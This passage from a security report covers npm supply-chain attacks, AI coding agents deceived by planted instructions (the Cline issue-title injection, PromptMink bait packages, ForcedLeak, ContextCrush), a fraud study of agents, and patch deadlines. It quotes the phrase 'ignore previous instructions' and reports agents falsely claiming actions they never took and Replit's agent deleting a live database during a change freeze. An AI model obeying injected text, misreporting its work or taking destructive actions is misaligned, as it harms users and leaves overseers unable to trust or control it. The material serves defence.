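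Some maintainers might be safer publishing by hand. The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* recommends this for security-critical packages with a few trusted maintainers, using strong sign-in from their own computers. But the axios attackers controlled the maintainer's computer, so publishing by hand only shifts the risk to maintainers' computers.

### Genuine records for malicious packages

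GDS K S points out in *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise* that the malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance records. The records were accurate because TanStack's real workflow had built the packages in its real repository, but that workflow had also loaded the attackers' files.

The same thing happened several times in the following months. On 1 June, attackers published malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages within 72 seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*. They had put a fake release workflow on temporary branches (side copies of a project's code). npm accepted it because the trust setting specified the workflow's filename but not the branch. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) notes that the provenance record correctly named the temporary branch, but nobody checked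 it.

A rule accepting only releases from a project's main branch would have caught the Red Hat attack, but not the next large one. On 4 August, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a package with about 127 million weekly downloads, and added malicious code directly to the main branch. The release again had valid provenance, and within hours the worm had spread to more than 1,280 packages, according to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*. The infected packages used install scripts, which npm had turned off by default a month earlier, so many developers and build servers were probably still using older versions of npm.

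CloudSEK, which investigated the dforge-mcp attack, wrote that "provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The attacker could already change the project's main branch, and altered the release workflow to publish automatically.

Provenance records can still reveal attacks that bypass a project's usual process. The axios attackers bypassed the project's automated workflow, so a tool that expected a record for every release would probably have flagged the malicious versions. The records also help investigators trace a bad release to the change that caused it. A missing or unexpected record is a good reason to reject a package, but packages with valid records still need other checks.

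### The flaw in Trusted Publishing

In October 2026, Bloom revealed that the wrong person could be behind a valid record. According to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026), npm identified a trusted repository by its name. It did not check the permanent number GitHub gives each repository, although GitHub included that number in the signed statement.

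If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, somebody else could often register the old name and add a workflow with the expected filename. They could then publish the package on npm without stealing anything. Bloom demonstrated this on its own package and counted more than 1,500 other exposed packages, with over 10 million downloads in total. It is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

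A package published this way would also have a valid provenance record, which would name the attacker's repository. Help Net Security suggests that users check whether the record names the repository the project should come from. This check helps users who know the project has moved, but someone relying on old documentation could see the name they expected.

In April, GitHub (2026) had already described the danger of recycled names for workflows that sign in to cloud services, and introduced permanent numbers there. Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new trust setting now expires after 48 hours unless the project uses it to publish, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub's statement is unclear on whether this also covers projects that had published before the change, so maintainers should check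 that every repository in their settings still belongs to them. Bloom says npm's connection to GitLab, a rival of GitHub, has the same weakness.

### Keep credentials away from installations

All these defences can fail, so limiting what a malicious package could steal also matters. The August worm spread so quickly partly because servers that installed packages also held credentials for publishing them. If one server installs packages and runs tests, and another publishes the result, malware on the first server can't steal publishing credentials. The publishing server should install as few packages as possible, because malware can reach it in the same way. Developers' computers are harder to protect because developers need access to many systems, but they can install unfamiliar packages in a sandbox without saved passwords.

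The software company Grafana Labs was one of the victims of the TanStack attack. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intrusion affected the company's GitHub environment but did not reach customers' production systems. Separate credentials for GitHub and production would explain this, and they would have limited the damage however the malicious package got in.

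## What must change when an organisation's own AI agents read and run outside material?

A malicious package can also get into a build because a coding agent chose it. An organisation that uses agents has to assume that something they read will eventually mislead them, so it has to limit in advance what a misled agent can do. Filters, better-trained models and human approval reduce the risk, but none is dependable enough on its own to protect an agent that can publish software or spend money.

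### How text becomes a command

A language model works on one long sequence of text. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that a stranger has reported:

1. The agent's software sends the model the developer's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as one that opens web pages and one that runs commands.
2. The model replies that it wants to open the bug report. The software fetches the report and adds its text to the sequence.
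3. The model processes the whole sequence again and chooses its next action. If the report contains a line telling agents to run a certain script first, that line now sits in the same sequence as the developer's request.
4. If the model chooses to run the script, the software runs it with whatever access the agent has.

Labels in the sequence show which text came from the developer and which came from the report, and AI companies train their models to treat the two differently. Because this behaviour is only learned, it sometimes fails. A programmer can make a database treat an entry purely as data, whatever it contains, but nobody has yet found an equivalent for language models.

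The misleading text can be in a web page, a package description or even the organisation's own records. In an attack called ForcedLeak, someone submitted instructions through a company's online enquiry form, which stored them as a sales lead. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) explains that when an employee asked an AI agent to process the lead, the agent looked up sensitive records and sent them out.

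Attackers can therefore deceive a coding agent as they would a user, then exploit the access it has as a program. Kürtz describes prompt injection as social engineering against AI agents, because the result depends partly on how convincing the text is. But a deceived agent can carry out the harmful action within seconds, faster than an employee would. An attacker who takes over an agent also gains what the Five Eyes agencies call its "excessive privileges" (ITPro, *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*).

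### PromptMink's persuasive packages

On 28 February 2026, a change that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author added a malicious package to an open-source cryptocurrency trading program. In *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, Pezo (2026) traces the package to a campaign that ReversingLabs calls PromptMink and attributes to the North Korean group Famous Chollima.

The attackers put the bait and the malware in separate packages. The bait packages performed useful cryptocurrency tasks and had boastful descriptions of how well they worked, which could make them look ideal to an agent searching for such a tool. They contained no malware themselves. Most of their dependencies were popular and genuine, but a few searched the computer for files likely to contain secrets and sent those files to the attackers.

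This arrangement made the campaign hard to stop. When npm removed one malicious package in October 2025, the attackers published identical code under another name the same day, then updated the bait to use it. The bait kept whatever reputation it had built up. ReversingLabs counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months.

Pezo thinks coding agents may have been the real targets, because the packages' descriptions were boastful and agents used the bait in two known cases. In one of them, a bot wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that a bait package had a function it needed. Two cases are suggestive but too few to support Pezo's further claim that the packages fooled agents more successfully than people. Attackers do have one clear advantage against agents, as Pezo also points out, because they can test a description on the same model before publishing it but can't rehearse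 on the employee they plan to deceive.

The description did harm because the agent could add a new dependency, and the program then ran it in an environment that held credentials. Checking that the package existed would not have helped, because these packages were real and worked. A short cooldown would not have helped much, since one of the malicious packages stayed on npm for months. The best protection would have been a rule that agents can install a package only if somebody has approved it and its dependencies.

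### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up another AI agent, based on Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests posted on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post one, and the agent could run shell commands, which are typed instructions that control a computer. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that an attacker could therefore put instructions in a report's title and trick the agent into running code on the machine that processed the report.

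The agent could not change Cline's code, but its workflow shared a cache with the workflow that published nightly test releases. As in the TanStack attack, an attacker could use the cache to reach the release workflow and steal its publishing credentials. Adnan Khan, who found the flaw, says in *Clinejection* that an attacker could have used those credentials to send malware to millions of developers.

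Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. The maintainers removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials. They deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page they used to check their work showed no active tokens. On 17 February, someone used the token they had missed to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a different AI agent. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later.

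*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) bases its figure on the download count, which usually includes scanners and mirrors as well as people. Rizwan says the attacker delivered no malicious code, because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. That description is generous, since the attacker gave people an agent with full access to their computers without their consent. However, the attacker could have done far worse with the same token.

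The most important permission was shell access, given to an agent that read text from anyone. Rizwan calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Without shell access, a misleading title could have produced a wrong label or a silly comment, but probably not a breach. Limiting the agent to read-only access to the code offered little protection because the agent shared a cache with something more powerful.

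### How common are malicious instructions?

Google searched an archive of public web pages for hidden instructions to AI systems and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). The increase doesn't show how common malicious instructions are, and many of the other instructions Google found were pranks or harmless requests. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which did a similar search, found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

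Components that extend agents can also contain malicious instructions. An MCP (Model Context Protocol) server gives an agent additional tools, such as database search. In tool poisoning, an attacker puts commands in the description the model reads to learn what a tool does. Skills, the instruction files that spread the invented package name react-codeshift, consist mostly of text written for the model to read.

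The security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. It found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of flagged MCP servers and 26% of flagged skills, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Code that ran during installation or loading appeared in 16% of flagged servers and no flagged skills, so a scanner that checks only for malicious code would miss many of these attacks. Among flagged skills, 44% contained instructions for agents to send data out.

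These are shares of components that already looked suspicious, so they don't mean that a quarter of all skills are dangerous. In July, the security company ESET gave a better idea of the overall rate. It examined 900,000 skills and considered more than 25,000 suspicious (about 3%) and more than 3,000 malicious (about 0.3%), according to *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026). Ox and ESET both sell security products and may define a malicious skill differently, so combining their figures would be a mistake.

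Ox's study also shows why some checks that work for packages are less useful here. Of the malicious components it covered, 82% were malicious in the first version observed, so there was no clean version to compare them with. And 67% of the MCP servers ran on their publishers' own computers, where a customer can't inspect the code or easily tell when it changes.

### Agents in conversation with fraudsters

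An attacker can also deceive an agent by talking to it. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulates more than 30 applications, including payment, shopping and messaging services, in which an AI agent acts for a user. Another model, GPT-5.4, played the fraudster and could only send messages, so any loss resulted from the agent's decision to pay or reveal something. The fraudster usually asked for a small amount first, such as $50 for parking, then for more.

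Half of the 320 tasks were in Chinese and half in English, with four levels of difficulty. At the two easier levels, the agent could ask a relative, who would truthfully deny the fraudster's story. At the third level it had nobody to ask, and at the hardest level an accomplice confirmed the lie. He and colleagues tested 11 models, but GPT-6 only in Chinese.

The fraudster's success rate in Chinese ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In English, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. No model made more than 32% of the possible checks on the fraudster's claims. The table shows how often the Chinese attacks succeeded with and without an added prompt injection, such as a message telling the agent to ignore its safety rules.

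| Agent | Deception alone | Deception with prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% |
| GLM-5 with safety instructions | 36.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after special training | 38.8% | 51.3% |

The agents also claimed to have done things they had not done. Opus 4.6 did this 195 times in the Chinese tasks without prompt injection. In one example, an agent told the fraudster it had called the police when it had called nobody. Safety instructions made GLM-5 lose less money but make more of these false claims.

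He and colleagues wanted to measure the models' own resistance, so their results don't show what would happen if a person had to approve each payment. They also counted small and large losses alike as successful attacks. GPT-6 lost an average of 67 yuan per task, compared with 3,536 for Qwen3-8B. The agents were personal assistants, and a coding agent might behave differently.

### Why filters and training give no guarantee

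A filter scans incoming text for signs of an attack, while training makes the model more likely to refuse it. Both are worth having because many attacks are crude. Forcepoint found ten on real websites by searching for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. A filter could search for the same phrases. One of the attacks told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal.

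But a filter can't block everything that sounds like an instruction, because agents need to read installation guides and bug reports. PromptMink's package descriptions worked as advertising and contained no obvious command for a filter to detect. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security described a planted file disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines. Its length and dull tone helped it get past a coding agent that refused shorter requests. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex obeyed the file in more than 90% of tests. A different file, which the researchers wrote for Claude Code, worked about half the time. Both products were vulnerable, but the attacks were too different to compare the products fairly.

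Training and safety instructions made a large difference in He and colleagues' study, but not consistently. With safety instructions, GPT-5.4 fell for only one of the 160 Chinese attacks, but for 45% of them once the fraudster added prompt injection. Opus 4.6 resisted attacks better when they included prompt injection, possibly because the blatant commands made the fraud easier to detect. Resistance to one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another.

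Even at GPT-5.4's best rate of 1 in 160, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why people tire of approving requests

Asking a person to approve every command makes approval a habit, which weakens it as a safeguard. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, the developer would approve harmless requests for an average of 100 working days before a malicious one arrived, and that one would probably look routine too. Kürtz lists security fatigue and the extra effort that security measures demand among the factors that shape how staff behave.

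Many tools let people avoid these interruptions by approving an action permanently. Ox Security tested this in Claude Code with an older, smaller model, Haiku 3.5. A malicious MCP server requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a file that could contain passwords and received it without another prompt. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, Anthropic replied that the permission worked as documented and that the model's ability to detect malicious content was not a security boundary.

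Another option is to let the agent run any command that an AI model judges to be safe. In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute showed that hidden text in a software library could mislead that model too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* explains that Claude Code and Codex ran a malicious program when a user asked them to review the library. An agent that reviews suspicious code should therefore have permission only to read it, as Roman Imankulov's did.

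People are more likely to pay attention to approval requests if they are rare. An organisation can let an agent work freely in a sandbox and require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing software, making payments, deleting data or granting access. This also protects against mistakes that involve no attacker. For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database containing records of more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes.

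The system that will carry out the action should make the request and show the exact payee and amount, or the exact files. The agent's own summary is not enough, because agents in He and colleagues' study often misreported what they had done. The system also has to block the action until a person answers, as the tests of GPT-6 Astra showed.

### Separate reading from publishing and paying

Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, warns against giving one agent text from outsiders, access to sensitive data and a way to communicate externally. In an attack called ContextCrush, a developer asked a coding agent for help, and the agent fetched documentation that an attacker had altered. The documentation contained hidden instructions to read local files and post their contents on a GitHub page the attacker controlled. Removing any one of the three would have stopped this attack. Yet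 Noma found that half of the MCP servers that could communicate externally had all three.

The safest way to sort bug reports is to have the agent that reads them choose one label from a fixed list, such as "bug" or "question". An ordinary program can then apply the label, so the worst a malicious report can do is get the wrong one. If the first agent instead writes a summary for a second agent that can publish software, the summary may include the attacker's instructions. Using two agents therefore doesn't help much unless the organisation also restricts what passes between them.

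Some jobs can't be divided so neatly. An agent that fixes a reported bug, for example, has to read the report and run code. It can do this in a sandbox that contains only a copy of the project and no passwords or publishing tokens, then submit its work as a pull request for someone to review. A separate system should hold the publishing credentials so that the agent can never reach them. Short-lived credentials are not enough by themselves, as the TanStack attack showed.

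The sandbox should block network connections by default and allow only those the task needs. This could have stopped PromptMink's malware from sending stolen files to the attackers' server. A list of approved websites can still let data out, though. ContextCrush sent data through GitHub, which most developers would approve, and ForcedLeak used a domain that was still on Salesforce's approved list. A proxy that checks each request is stricter and could, for instance, let an agent download from GitHub but not post there.

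### An inventory with named owners

An organisation can't restrict agents it doesn't know about, so it should keep an inventory of them. For each agent, the inventory should record its owner, what outside text it reads, what it can change, which credentials it can reach, and which MCP servers and skills it uses. The owner should be a named person, because somebody has to decide whether the agent still needs its permissions and switch it off if it misbehaves.

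Ox suggests asking who controls each tool an agent connects to, whether anyone can verify the code it runs, and whether the organisation will know when that code changes. In an earlier study of 5,095 MCP server addresses, Ox found that more than 2% no longer worked and that some were available to buy. Someone who bought one could impersonate the old server, so organisations should remove unused connections.

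Cline's experience suggests that, after replacing a credential, the owner should also try the old one to confirm that it no longer works. Cline now does this instead of relying on a management page.

Logs should record each command an agent ran, each file it opened and each message it sent, together with the outside text it had just read. The agent's own account of its work should not replace these logs. Even good logs may not explain why an agent did something, because a skill can influence the model without leaving a separate trace. The agent should also be unable to alter the logs. The Five Eyes agencies warn that a malfunctioning or malicious agent could delete them, according to InfoCom's *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026).

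### What official guidance recommends

Agencies from the Five Eyes countries published their first joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026, seven weeks before their leaders' joint warning about AI. The 30-page guidance contains more than 100 recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The UK's NCSC, a co-author, issued its own interim advice on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended action. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, says the agency will replace this advice with formal guidance.

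| Subject | Joint guidance, May 2026 | NCSC interim advice, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where to use agents | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only, starting small | Decide how much autonomy the system needs; use stronger controls where the risk is higher |
| Identity and credentials | A verified identity for each agent; temporary credentials | A distinct identity for each agent; credentials limited to the task and short-lived where possible |
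| Network | Encrypt communication with other agents and services | Block connections by default where possible; allow only those required |
| Human control | Approval for high-impact actions | Named responsibility and real-time monitoring for higher-risk activity |
| When something goes wrong | Put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency | Be able to halt the agent immediately, including by cutting its network access |

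The two documents agree on most controls, as their shared authorship would suggest, but they differ on where organisations should use agents. The joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), limits agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and suggests that some repetitive work might be better eliminated than automated. A coding agent that writes software for customers hardly fits that description, so many organisations have probably already gone beyond this advice. The NCSC's version is more useful to them because it also covers riskier uses.

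The NCSC also warns organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, and says an agent may find weaknesses in its own sandbox. Credentials should therefore stay out of the sandbox even when it seems secure. In December, the US agency CISA published further guidance on defending against AI-driven attacks, which Eddy (2026) describes in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

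A small team can't work through more than 100 recommendations at once, so it could start by finding every agent that reads text from strangers and removing that agent's shell access and any credentials it can reach. If an agent needs to run commands to do its job, the team should first move it to a sandbox.

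## How fast must organisations patch, isolate and recover?

If a flaw could let attackers take over a system they can reach from the internet, the organisation should aim to fix the flaw or block access to the system within hours. Many other flaws can wait for weeks. Some attacks begin before a patch exists, so even an organisation that patches quickly has to be able to disconnect systems and restore them.

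### Why a patch helps attackers

Suppliers usually announce a flaw and publish a patch at about the same time. Attackers then work out how to exploit the flaw while organisations install the patch. An organisation is at risk from the moment a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) exists until it has patched every affected machine or blocked the way in.

A patch gives attackers a strong clue to the flaw it fixes, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program and see which lines changed. This is much easier than searching the whole program for a mistake. Condon, of the security company VulnCheck, expects attackers to turn patches into exploits "in short order", according to MalwareTips' *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*.

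AI can speed up both the comparison and the trial and error that follows. Koch cites an experiment in which an AI agent read the published descriptions of a small set of known flaws and exploited a substantial share of them. The other models and scanners tested exploited none. The NCSC said in May 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. The Australian Cyber Security Centre now warns that attackers may use AI to develop exploits within hours.

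### How quickly attackers exploit flaws, and how quickly organisations fix them

Published figures for the time to exploitation range from a week before the patch to 80 days after a flaw's announcement, largely because they measure different things. In the table, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures from the patch's release (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). VulnCheck measures from the day a flaw's entry appears in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (Garrity (2026), *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). The patching figures come from Verizon's annual study of breaches, described in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

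| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time from patch to exploitation (Mandiant) | −7 days in 2025 (estimate) | −1 day in 2024; 63 days in 2018 |
| Median time from CVE entry to exploitation (VulnCheck) | 80 days in the first half of 2026 | 120 days in 2025 |
| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of the CVE entry (VulnCheck) | 23.4% in the first half of 2026 | 28.9% in 2025 |
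| Median time to patch a flaw fully (Verizon) | 43 days | 32 days a year earlier |
| Share of known exploited flaws that organisations fully fixed (Verizon) | 26% in 2025 | 38% a year earlier |

The mean can be −7 days even when most patches come out before attacks begin. Suppose attackers began exploiting two flaws 60 and 10 days before their patches came out, and three others 1, 5 and 29 days after. The mean is −7 days. A few zero-days that attackers used for months can therefore pull the mean below zero even if quick patching would have helped in many other cases.

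VulnCheck's median has a different weakness, because it covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Most flaws never enter that group. The number VulnCheck added to it in the first half of 2026 equalled 1.4% of the CVE entries published in that period. The starting date is also imperfect, as Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine, because some flaws become public before they get a CVE entry.

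The gap between Verizon's 43 days and VulnCheck's 80 doesn't show that organisations usually patch in time. Attackers had already used nearly a quarter of the exploited flaws by the day of the CVE entry, and half within 80 days. Verizon's two figures must also count different things, because organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws and so can't have fully fixed most of them within 43 days. CISO Platform reports that even in strong programmes, 60% to 70% of known exploited flaws were still open after seven days.

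The decline does not necessarily mean that organisations were making less effort. The typical one had 16 known exploited flaws to patch, up from 11 the year before. Verizon's report compares this to a treadmill that keeps speeding up, according to Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. His company, Qualys, contributed more than a billion records to the study and sells vulnerability-management tools. The data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so that surge can't explain the decline.

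Garrity found little sign that AI had caused a wave of exploitation by mid-2026. The number of CVE entries rose by 45% in six months, but attackers exploited only about 200 new flaws within 31 days of publication, much the same as in the two previous years. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers were known to have exploited 14, a similar proportion to other flaws. But evidence of exploitation often takes months to appear, and these figures end before the release of GPT-6 Astra. They give organisations good reason to doubt that every new flaw is an emergency, but weaker reason to expect exploitation to stay at this level.

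*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploits were still the most common way into the organisations Mandiant investigated in 2025, accounting for 32% of intrusions. But fast patching would not have stopped some of the newest AI-driven attacks. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes several British incidents since September involving autonomous hacking tools. The NCSC said the attackers used weak passwords and exposed interfaces, and did not need unpatched flaws.

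### Official deadlines

Cyber Essentials gives organisations 14 days to fix serious flaws. In December 2026, the NCSC called for much faster action in response to AISI's latest tests of OpenAI's models (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, advised organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities in connected systems "within hours, not days". This can include blocking access to a flaw until a patch is ready. The hours target is advice, but organisations must meet the 14-day limit to be certified under Cyber Essentials.

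US federal agencies have binding deadlines. CISA (2026) set them on 10 June, replacing older rules, and said AI might leave defenders even less time between a patch and its exploitation. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting the new limits. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* explains that each deadline depends on four questions:

- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
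- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack?
- Would the flaw give them total control of the software, or all the information on the system?

| Flaw and system | Neither automatable nor total control | Automatable only | Total control only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the list, not exposed | Next major upgrade | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
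| Not on the list, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| On the list, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| On the list, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

CISA's directive gives staff longer to fix most flaws so that they can fix a few faster. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws needed fixing within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them yet.

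CISA's list of exploited flaws is a weak point in the US rules because it is incomplete. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines to observe attacks, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against them. CISA had listed only 12 of those flaws. VulnCheck has an interest in pointing this out because it maintains a rival list, but an organisation that copies the US rules should still act on credible reports of exploitation from other sources.

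For exposed systems, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends rapidly patching flaws of every severity, because attackers may use AI to combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. The US rules would allow 60 days for some of those minor flaws. The Australian approach seems safer for exposed systems, which should be few, while the US approach is more practical for everything else.

### One flaw and three patching speeds

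Suppose a supplier publishes a patch for a company's remote-access server, and attackers have a working exploit one day later. From then on, they have a 10% chance of breaking in each day. If the server stays vulnerable for *d* days after the exploit appears, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.9ᵈ. The last column shows what happens if attackers had the exploit a week before the patch.

| Company patches after | Days at risk | Chance of a break-in | Chance if the exploit came a week before the patch |
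|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 days | 1 | 10% | 61% |
| 6 hours | 0 | 0% | 53% |

The 10% figure is invented, and attackers tend to use a zero-day on a few chosen targets first, so the last column probably exaggerates the risk to an ordinary firm. But it still shows why patching within hours can't be the only defence. Patching also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so CISA requires agencies to check for one in the most serious cases.

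A rushed patch can cause an outage. Suppose that installing it after six hours, with little testing, has a 5% chance of stopping the server for half a day, and that testing until the second day would remove this risk but add a 10% chance of a break-in. The company should patch at once unless the outage would do more than twice as much harm as the break-in. That is unlikely for a remote-access server, but it could be true of equipment that keeps hospital patients alive. For an internal system that attackers can't easily reach, the daily risk of a break-in might be a hundredth as large, and testing first would usually be better.

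A company can reduce the risk of an outage by patching one server first, checking that it works and keeping the old version ready to restore. Some suppliers offer "hot patching", which installs a fix without a restart. The NCSC recommends it where possible, along with automatic updates, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*.

### When a release should skip the cooldown

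Organisations can patch urgent flaws in installed software within hours and still follow the advice to wait at least a day before installing other new package versions, in case those contain malicious code. Most releases fix nothing urgent, so waiting does little harm. Updates for firewalls and operating systems normally come directly from the supplier rather than through a public package registry, so the waiting period for packages need not delay them.

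A package release should skip the wait only if it meets all these conditions:

1. A source other than the release itself confirms the flaw and names the version that fixes it. This could be a national agency or a security team that has reproduced the problem.
2. The organisation uses the vulnerable feature somewhere an attacker could reach it.
3. The new version contains the fix and little else. In particular, it adds no unexplained dependencies or install scripts.
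4. It works in a sandbox that holds no credentials.

All other updates wait, including releases that merely promise "security improvements". If a genuine fix is part of a large update, the organisation can turn off the vulnerable feature while it checks the rest of the update. This rule follows from how the attacks work, but no trial supports it yet.

The rule can fail if an attacker controls a maintainer's account. The axios attackers used their access to delete warnings, and they could also have announced an urgent fix. Vulnerability databases may repeat what a maintainer reports, so two matching announcements can have the same source. An organisation that can't get independent confirmation should block the vulnerable feature and wait.

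It can also fail when maintainers fix a flaw quietly to avoid alerting attackers. An attacker may still find the flaw by comparing the versions, while the organisation treats the release as routine. A 24-hour cooldown delays the fix by only a day, which is a good argument against a month-long one.

The number of fixes is another difficulty. In *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, NCSC New Zealand expects people to use AI extensively to find flaws in open-source software, because anyone can read the code. It recommends ranking flaws by their severity, how easily attackers can exploit them and how accessible the systems are. It also recommends keeping a software bill of materials, a list of the components in each program. Without one, staff may spend hours finding out whether they use an affected package. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also advises choosing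 suppliers that release security patches separately from new features, which would make the third condition much easier to meet.

### When there is no patch to install

Suppliers no longer write patches for many old systems, and some industrial equipment is too difficult to update. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* points out that the three-day US deadline assumes a patch or other remedy exists. ITPro reports that energy companies still have systems that were not designed to connect to the internet.

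Taking an old system off the internet is usually the best protection if staff can't scan, patch or monitor it properly, and Haigh recommends doing so. Staff can still reach the system through a VPN, but the VPN is itself exposed to the internet and needs fast patching.

If the system has to stay connected, network separation can restrict it to the connections it needs. An old laboratory instrument, for example, may only need to send results to one server, though the separation won't protect it from that server.

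An organisation can temporarily block the vulnerable part of a program. Koch reports that when researchers disclosed the Copy Fail flaw in Linux, the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used version, published instructions for disabling the affected component until a fix was ready. An organisation can do this only if it doesn't rely on that component. It can also use a filter to block known attack requests, though an attacker may find a request that the filter misses.

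Detection matters most when none of this is possible, but it is difficult on VPN devices and routers because the usual monitoring software can't run on them. Kutscher says spies target these devices for that reason, and describes malware called BRICKSTORM that stayed in some networks for nearly 400 days. An organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days could not have found out how such an intruder got in. Organisations should send these devices' logs to a separate system and keep them for more than a year.

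Every temporary measure needs an owner and an end date, or a filter meant to last a week may still be the only protection years later. The NCSC says that when technology no longer gets updates, organisations must replace it or restore the supplier's support.

### A rehearsed response

Attackers may have prepared the next stage of an intrusion before anyone reads the first alert. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. The median time between the first break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Kutscher. The first group now often installs the second group's malware straight away. The second group still has work to do after the handover before files are at risk, but a routine malware alert can be the start of a serious attack, so staff shouldn't leave it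 until the next day.

A person can't respond in seconds, so an organisation should decide in advance which actions software may take alone. Disconnecting one laptop is a good choice because it is easy to reverse, but software shouldn't shut down a whole factory alone, especially since an attacker could cause a shutdown by triggering a false alarm.

The written plan should specify who may disconnect an important server at night without asking permission, and how staff will communicate if email is down. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends testing whether the organisation can quickly block network traffic and reset every password. Staff may discover in a rehearsal that only one of them knows how to do this, or that the instructions are on the server they would have to disconnect.

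### Recovery from a clean backup

A backup may contain the intruder's malware as well as the organisation's data. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, and for 122 days in espionage cases. A firm that keeps only a week of backups would therefore have had nothing from before the break-in in more than half of those cases. A safer recovery works like this:

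1. Staff disconnect the affected systems and save the logs for investigators.
2. Investigators estimate when the intruder got in and which accounts they used.
3. Staff rebuild the computers from trusted installation files. They restore data from the most recent backup they can check, and avoid restoring old programs.
4. They fix the original weakness and replace passwords, keys and session tokens.
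5. They reconnect the most important services first and watch for the intruder's return.

If staff reconnect before the fourth step, the same attacker can get straight back in. An AI agent that still had a working password could do this within minutes.

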